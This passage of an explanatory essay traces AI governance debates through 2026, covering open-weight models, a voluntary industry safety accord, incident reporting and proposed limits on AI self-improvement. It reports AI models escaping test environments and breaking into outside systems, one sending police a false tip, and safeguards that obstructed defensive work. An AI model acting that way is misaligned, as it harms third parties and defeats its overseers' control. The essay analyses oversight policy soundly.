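Most people would have to rent the chips from a cloud provider, which a government can regulate. A foreign army or a well-funded criminal group could buy its own chips or rent them in another country. Smaller models with similar abilities would need fewer chips.

Thomas would use this leverage by regulating the companies that run open models. A government agency would test the models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. American companies could offer only registered models, and they would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. He accepts that this would cover businesses better than individuals, but says businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may be true of accidents, but is less likely to be true of deliberate attacks, which are the main reason for testing models for cyber and biological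 abilities.

Some US officials reportedly considered the simpler measure of banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into whether Chinese developers were stealing American technology. Kahn reported speculation that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, or had obtained advanced Nvidia chips despite export controls.

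### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to oppose a ban. He shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. Google signed the letter and OpenAI joined after the first version came out, but Anthropic did not sign.

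The signers argued that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI cheaply and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admitted that a developer cannot control weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought openness could improve safety, because more researchers could look for flaws and defenders would have tools as good as the attackers'. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

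Some recent evidence supported the argument about defenders. In July the AI platform Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models had got in the way, according to a Fortune report listed in Kahn's newsletter.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was sceptical of the signers' motives. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The software company Replit builds its products on other companies' models and would benefit from lower prices. OpenAI sells closed models, but the government had just delayed one of them, so OpenAI had reason to worry about officials deciding which models companies could offer.

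The letter is compatible with more regulation than its tone suggests. The signers opposed "premature restrictions" on open models but supported rigorous evaluation and protections against demonstrated harms. Google could therefore sign it without contradicting Hassabis, whose plan would test open and closed models alike. The signers did not say whether they would accept a compulsory test that an open model could fail.

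Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied this and called harmless open models a public good. He said a ban would not address either of his two main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret, so barring American companies from using its public models would make no difference. The second is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack. The law-abiding American businesses that a ban would restrict are unlikely to carry out such an attack.

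Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling
- action against large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release

He disagreed most directly with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place. The answer probably depends on the type of attack. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, so defenders may gain more from open models in cybersecurity than in biology. Pre-release tests could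 show which abilities a model has, but not how quickly society would respond to an attack.

Amodei's case against a ban is convincing, but it exposes a weakness in his proposal. An American test could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's cooperation, which he thought possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Until then, his chip controls would do more than his tests to limit foreign open models, but would only slow their development.

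### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, has released many open models, considered concentrated power the greater danger. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He argued that if everyone had a "personal superintelligence", a few companies and governments could not control the future. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he developed the argument in a longer manifesto on 10 August, comparing AI to earlier inventions that people had feared but that made them more prosperous and free.

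The events of June support part of his case. Washington cut allied governments off from Anthropic's models overnight, but it could not have done that to a government running a downloaded model on its own computers. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which protects its users from arbitrary orders but also means that a dangerous model can't be withdrawn.

However, wide access does not create a balance of power if attack is much easier than defence. Suppose ten million people have a model that can help make a biological weapon, and one in a million of them wants to make one. That is ten potential attackers, and the other users' good intentions would do little to stop them. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger for models that have passed a biology test than for untested ones.

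Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were evaluating had broken into outside systems. Loss of control had been mostly a forecast in the June and July plans, but now there were examples. The models had caused harm during internal testing, so a review shortly before release might come too late to prevent it. In the dispute over open-weight models, supporters could now point out that keeping a model on a company's own servers did not guarantee safety, while opponents could point out that the company could at least shut a closed model down afterwards.

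On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

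Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included many senior researchers but were a small minority of the staff, about 10% at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI by a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

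The request goes well beyond the testing in the three plans, which mainly concern whether a model is safe enough for the public, not how fast a company uses its models to build better ones. To pace development, governments would have to know how fast that work was going, agree on who could order a slowdown, and verify that every company had complied. Hassabis and Altman had both raised the idea of restraining the race, but neither had explained how to do it.

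The signers differed on where to begin. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted American companies to start by disclosing more about training and internal use. His colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Another OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, warned that a joint slowdown could break competition law.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thought the statement too mild. He objected that "security measures" would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but defended the vague wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The vague wording explains the long list of names, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any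 particular slowdown.

Building the tools early makes sense even if nobody ever uses them, because governments could not develop reliable verification during a crisis. But a body that could slow every developer would hold the kind of concentrated power that Zuckerberg feared. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that such a regulator could punish companies that fell out of political favour or force them to build backdoors for intelligence agencies. The June directive gave American developers reason to take that risk seriously.

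Altman tried to support both openness and restraint. OpenAI had signed the letter on open weights, and on 29 July he told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he had also discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that he wanted the government, not any one company, to control the tools and decide when to use them.

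These positions are consistent as long as open models stay well behind the frontier. A government could then slow the few companies at the front without restricting anyone else. Kimi K3 made that harder because people anywhere could download a frontier model and use it to help with AI research, and an order to OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop them.

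## From plans to a voluntary accord, August to October

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that Trump had ordered in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline, but that officials would not publish the framework or say who had seen it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that they also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

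### The secret review framework

Most of what the public knows comes from the June order and from people who attended a closed meeting on 4 August. More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to go through the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The fullest account is in Chinese, by 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the business news service Yicai. With the June order, it gives these terms:

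- **Models:** closed models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now.
- **Agencies:** the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security designed the process. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered.
- **Time:** up to 30 days of early access before release.
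- **After a bad result:** no known consequence. The June order rules out using the scheme to require a licence.

These terms may not have been final, since attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The White House had not put any one official in charge, so the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the work with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

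Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had little visible influence on the framework. Axios had described the summer's competing plans as attempts to shape which risks it covered. All three men wanted tests for biological weapons and loss of control, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government tested for hacking.

Because the review excluded open-weight models, a developer could avoid it by releasing a model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The exclusion was understandable for Chinese developers, who had no reason to accept a voluntary American test, but American companies also publish open models.

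Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. A company could know how long a review takes, who decides and how to object without learning anything that would help it pass. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask for its criteria and the basis of the June restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to write public rules to replace improvised instructions that kept changing.

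Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance system". She said companies could refuse in theory, but not once the White House considered a model a national security risk. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports her view.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His June plan had been mainly about whether a model was safe enough to sell. He now called for companies to develop frontier models more slowly and for more government oversight.

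Between June and September, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their models got out of control during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported incidents too. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees, which asked only for the tools needed to slow down later.

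Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Agreement was broader than in July, when competitors had mostly praised a voluntary testing body. But this support did not commit Hassabis or Musk to a particular speed limit or to a law enforcing one, and each company still had to trust the others to slow down.

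On 28 September, OpenAI independently halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. No outsider could have ordered the halt or prevented OpenAI from ending it. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Trump responded on 14 September by dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Two weeks later he invited the executives to the White House.

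### The accord of 29 September

The meeting produced a two-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump posted on Truth Social. He signed it, as did Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk (for xAI), Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Of the three men who had published plans that summer, only Amodei signed in person.

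The companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
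2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but promised to carry out the steps regardless.

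Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Much of this is compulsory for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a separate board inspects the outside auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord includes no such inspections or penalties.

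Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps promised in the accord or had committed to them before. The accord could still improve on existing practice if it made every signatory do what only the more careful ones had done.

The board committee might help most. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns, which went unheeded, months before the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A committee that heard directly from the people running the controls would make such warnings harder to ignore. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late.

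### What the accord took from the three plans

The table shows the closest match in the plans for each part of the accord. A match does not prove that the signatories copied the plans, since outside audits and board committees are common in other industries.

| Part of the accord | Closest match in the three plans | What the accord leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | The risk areas in Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals | A level of danger at which a company must stop |
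| Internal team that checks the controls | Anthropic's named executive who certifies compliance every year | A certificate that a regulator can check |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's certified assessors | Government certification and published findings |
| Independent board committee | None; Hassabis wanted independent directors for the Standards Body, not for each company | A report to anyone outside the company |
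| Regular meetings on standards | Hassabis's Standards Body | Permanent testers, secret tests and federal oversight |
| Possible later law | Hassabis's move from voluntary to compulsory tests | A date or condition for making the steps compulsory |

Like Amodei's plan, the accord includes outside evaluation, but it gives evaluators a narrower job. Anthropic wanted them to say whether they agreed with a developer's estimate of the risk. Under the accord, they assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is closer to the compliance audit in Illinois. A control can work as intended and still be too weak. The accord also gives the government no power to block a model, which was Amodei's main request in June.

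Like Hassabis's plan, the accord starts with a voluntary system that the industry pays for. But his central proposal was that one outside body should test every frontier model before release, using the same tests for all. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and none has to submit a model before launch. In August, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, was promoting a weaker version, in which an industry-backed body under federal supervision would verify voluntary safety audits. The accord does not create that body either, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning one of their own.

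The accord includes neither Altman's forum nor OpenAI's proposal for evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The United States and China had agreed the week before, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. But Trump said on the day of the accord that he did not want to cooperate too much, "because we're leading". An international system for deciding who gets access to frontier models would have needed much more cooperation than the incident channel.

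The accord goes further than Hassabis's plan in one respect. Its controls apply during training, so they cover models that no customer has used.

Suppose an internal team finds, 20 days before launch, that a model gives serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The company adds filters, the outside auditor checks that they work as designed, and the board committee receives a report. The directors can let the launch go ahead on time or delay it, but either way the company does not have to tell the government or the public. OpenAI's June blueprint would at least have required the company to publish CAISI's findings.

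### Who would punish a breach

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "really" be policing each other. To do that, they would need access to information about one another's operations. The four layers give neither Google nor OpenAI, for example, a right to read the other's audits. A competitor would usually learn of a failure only when it became public, as with the break-ins.

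There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it, and Mascellino reported that it created no new regulatory requirements. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, in Trump's first term, so he knew the kind of self-regulation that Hassabis had based his plan on.

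A public promise can have legal effects even if the document has no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has punished firms for breaking their published privacy promises. It might try the same with a company that advertised outside audits and never carried them out. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

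California may offer a more direct route, because SB 53 holds large developers to their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the four layers into its framework and then skipped the outside audit, the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The company could avoid this risk by keeping the accord's promises out of the framework.

People harmed by a model can also sue. OpenAI already faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Lawsuits could give companies a reason to take the audits seriously, but suits come after the damage, and victims have to show what went wrong inside a company that holds most of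 the evidence.

Supporters presented the accord as a first step. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Zuckerberg said "this is a start", a fair description given that the companies could agree on the accord within weeks of Amodei's essay, while a statute would have taken much longer. Amodei was more guarded. Standing with the president after the meeting, he said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion".

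### Why Congress passed no law

Earlier that day, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

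The president's opposition made a law very unlikely. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A bill would probably not have reached the president at all. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely decides which bills reach a vote, and he mostly deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

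Congress had a poor record on technology even without this obstacle. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety stalled repeatedly. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it had not passed a budget.

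Johnson gave another explanation, saying that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Anthropic had a similar reason for not asking for detailed rules in 2023. But such progress is an argument for a law that sets up an agency and lets it update the tests, as all three plans would in some form.

Some politicians also distrusted the people asking for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticises technology companies, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in. Trump's allies were suspicious of Anthropic because of its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about AI. Lawmakers had an obvious reason to doubt executives who called their products dangerous while racing to build them. Yet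 Congress left those executives to check their own models. Anyone who distrusts them should prefer a statute, even one the companies helped to write, to a voluntary accord.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed less than the outcome suggests. Members of both parties thought AI needed more safeguards, and the House had a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. A conference in Washington that September featured Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally.

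Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest alternative that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would apply even if every evaluator considered a system safe, whereas Amodei's plan would allow any model that passed its evaluations to be sold, however capable it was. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists, a danger with any law that has to define a future technology by its early signs. The bill did not become law.

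### The October demand for incident reports

In October the White House took a firmer line after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and warned that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the warning and called it a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

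No federal statute clearly imposes such a duty on AI developers. A president cannot create one by announcement, because an order to private companies needs a basis in a law or in the Constitution. Several existing laws come close:

- California's SB 53 requires incident reports only to the state, and its narrow definition would probably exclude a false tip that hurt nobody.
- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to the federal government within 72 hours. The duty falls on an organisation that suffers a serious incident, so it would apply to a power company whose network a model entered, but not obviously to the model's developer.
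- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally without permission. It does not require anyone to report an intrusion, and prosecutors would have trouble proving a company's intent if its model acted alone.

The nearest precedent for a federal reporting duty is Biden's revoked order on safety tests, which relied on the Defense Production Act. If the Trump administration used the same act, it would be reviving an approach many Republicans had called an overreach.

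The demand that companies repair the harm has a somewhat stronger legal basis, since victims can often sue for damages. But a court, not the White House, would decide what the company owed in each case.

The companies had good reason to comply anyway. They had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could force a model offline. A developer that concealed an incident could expect less patience the next time it needed the government's goodwill.

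Informal pressure of this kind may produce reports, but companies have to guess what to include. If a model sends one mistaken email to a city office, only the more cautious companies might report it. Anthropic's June framework would have made reporting a duty under federal law, with a list of reportable incidents, a deadline and fines. A company could then have challenged an unreasonable demand in court, and the government could have punished a failure to report without threatening to shut down a product.

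## New proposals from all three, 30 November to December

On Monday 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis took new positions within hours of one another. Amodei published another essay on slowing AI down. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI should become, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for an international pact. In their summer plans, the three had mostly addressed whether a finished model was safe enough for the public, but now they were also asking whether companies should build the next one yet.

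### Amodei's outline for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's June framework required a risk report only every six months.

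The earlier assessment would also be harder to do well, because before training there is no model to test. A company would have to predict the model's abilities from its size and training data and the behaviour of earlier models. The second assessment, before internal use, could correct a bad prediction, but by then the company would have paid for the training and would want to use the result.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". They could notice a problem while staff were still discussing it, whereas the June evaluators would mostly have reviewed finished reports. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. People who share an office with the staff they check may grow reluctant to criticise them, so it would matter who paid the evaluators and who could remove them.

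Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a passage VandeHei and Allen quote. In June he had asked only for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release, which would not have stopped the models that broke into outside systems during testing in July. But the new power would be easier to abuse, because an official who can stop a company from training its next model threatens all its future products, not just one launch. The court review and equal treatment that Anthropic proposed in June would therefore matter even more.

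Amodei had also become more protective of state law. The June framework accepted that a strong federal system could override state rules, and Anthropic's leaked October bill would have overridden several. In November, he wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if Congress chose 15 days. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both state law and liability.

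### A wait before a model can help build the next

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, and compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He thought models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to "in the near future".

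If a company finished training a model on 1 March, it could not use the model for this research until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or 30 May under a 90-day rule. In the meantime its researchers would carry on with the previous model, which limits the delay. A rough formula for the working time that they lose is:

days lost = days of waiting × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new model)

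If research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and would go twice as fast with the new one, a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2) = 15 days. If AI later does most of the research, and the two speeds are 5 and 10 times, the same wait delays it by 30 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a detailed model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not add that much time.

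Their figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed. Waiting would also give evaluators two or three months with a new AI model before it influenced the next one. If they found that it deceived its users, the company could fix the problem before it had written any of its successor's code. The extra testing time would be worth having even if superintelligence arrived on almost the same date, but only if the company did not shorten the tests to make up for lost time.

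### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress:

- It moved the start of pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security work by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers had improved.
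- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following.
- For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities.

The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. VandeHei and Allen linked the delay to an Axios report from the week before, which said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

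Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But one company can give up a large part of its lead without slowing the field much if its competitors keep training as before. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, since Anthropic's delay alone gives little reason to feel safer.

Critics focused on the 14-day wait. Amodei described it as an experiment and said the wait might grow longer, but it was less than a quarter of the minimum he recommended for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors to release new models. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to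 driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to about 85 km/h when he needed to stop the car.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's conduct worked against its proposals. He wrote that the company is racing to superintelligence, which leads its competitors to race too, and he considered the safety standard it sets for them "woefully inadequate".

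Amodei had defended this strategy in his essay, writing that Anthropic leads so that it can pull competitors towards better practices, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he considered a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

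The facts support part of each side's case. The evaluator METR found in November that AI help was nearly doubling the pace at which Anthropic's models improved, so the company was already doing some of what it warned about. The delay and the paused releases also cost it money, which a warning alone would not have done. But Anthropic's promise to stop depends on what it comes to believe, so outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping the promise. Anthropic can also set a good example without being in the lead, as Amodei accepts, although he thinks the example has more force when it leads.

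### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

People were discussing a cap on AI's intelligence before OpenAI proposed one. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that the idea was a main topic at The Curve, an early October conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders.

Altman and Brockman based their OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the principles that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that nobody should pass a limit without first demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Passing the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

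Altman and Brockman warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding" might be beyond human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. If so, a model could pass every test of its behaviour and still be too capable to build, a possibility that none of the summer plans allowed for. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

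The memo also returns to Altman's July worry about racing. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. The company said it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

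Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the memo a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the principle, because a company that accepted it would have to stop at some point and prove something. But the criticism does fit the memo as it stands, which would let each company decide where that point was and whether its own proof was good enough.

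### How perplexity would work as a limit

OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that much of what people do to improve models makes use of intelligence that models gain by learning to predict a very large body of text.

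To measure it, researchers show the model a passage one token at a time and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the passage has four tokens and an older model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A newer model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

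A lower score means a more capable model, so a limit on capability is a minimum score. If companies set the minimum at 3, they could train the older model freely, but they could not train the newer one until they had shown, for example, that they could reliably monitor a model that capable.

The score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. A third model might give the whole passage the same probability as the older one, 1/256, but split it into eight tokens. Its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2, half the older model's, although it predicts the text no better. Measuring the score per character would fix this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) listed the token problem as one of two obvious weaknesses. The other was that perplexity covers only pretraining.

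On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit:

1. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.
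2. Developers could easily game it.
3. It would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a limit on loss would not slow them.

OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Its pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the size of this gap. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a common index of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall:

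6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more money into methods the cap didn't cover.

Ivanov also gave an extreme example of how to game the score. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinitely bad perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives that text zero probability, but it could be very capable otherwise. Inspectors would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. They could reduce the risk by choosing the test passages themselves and examining the model before and after reinforcement learning.

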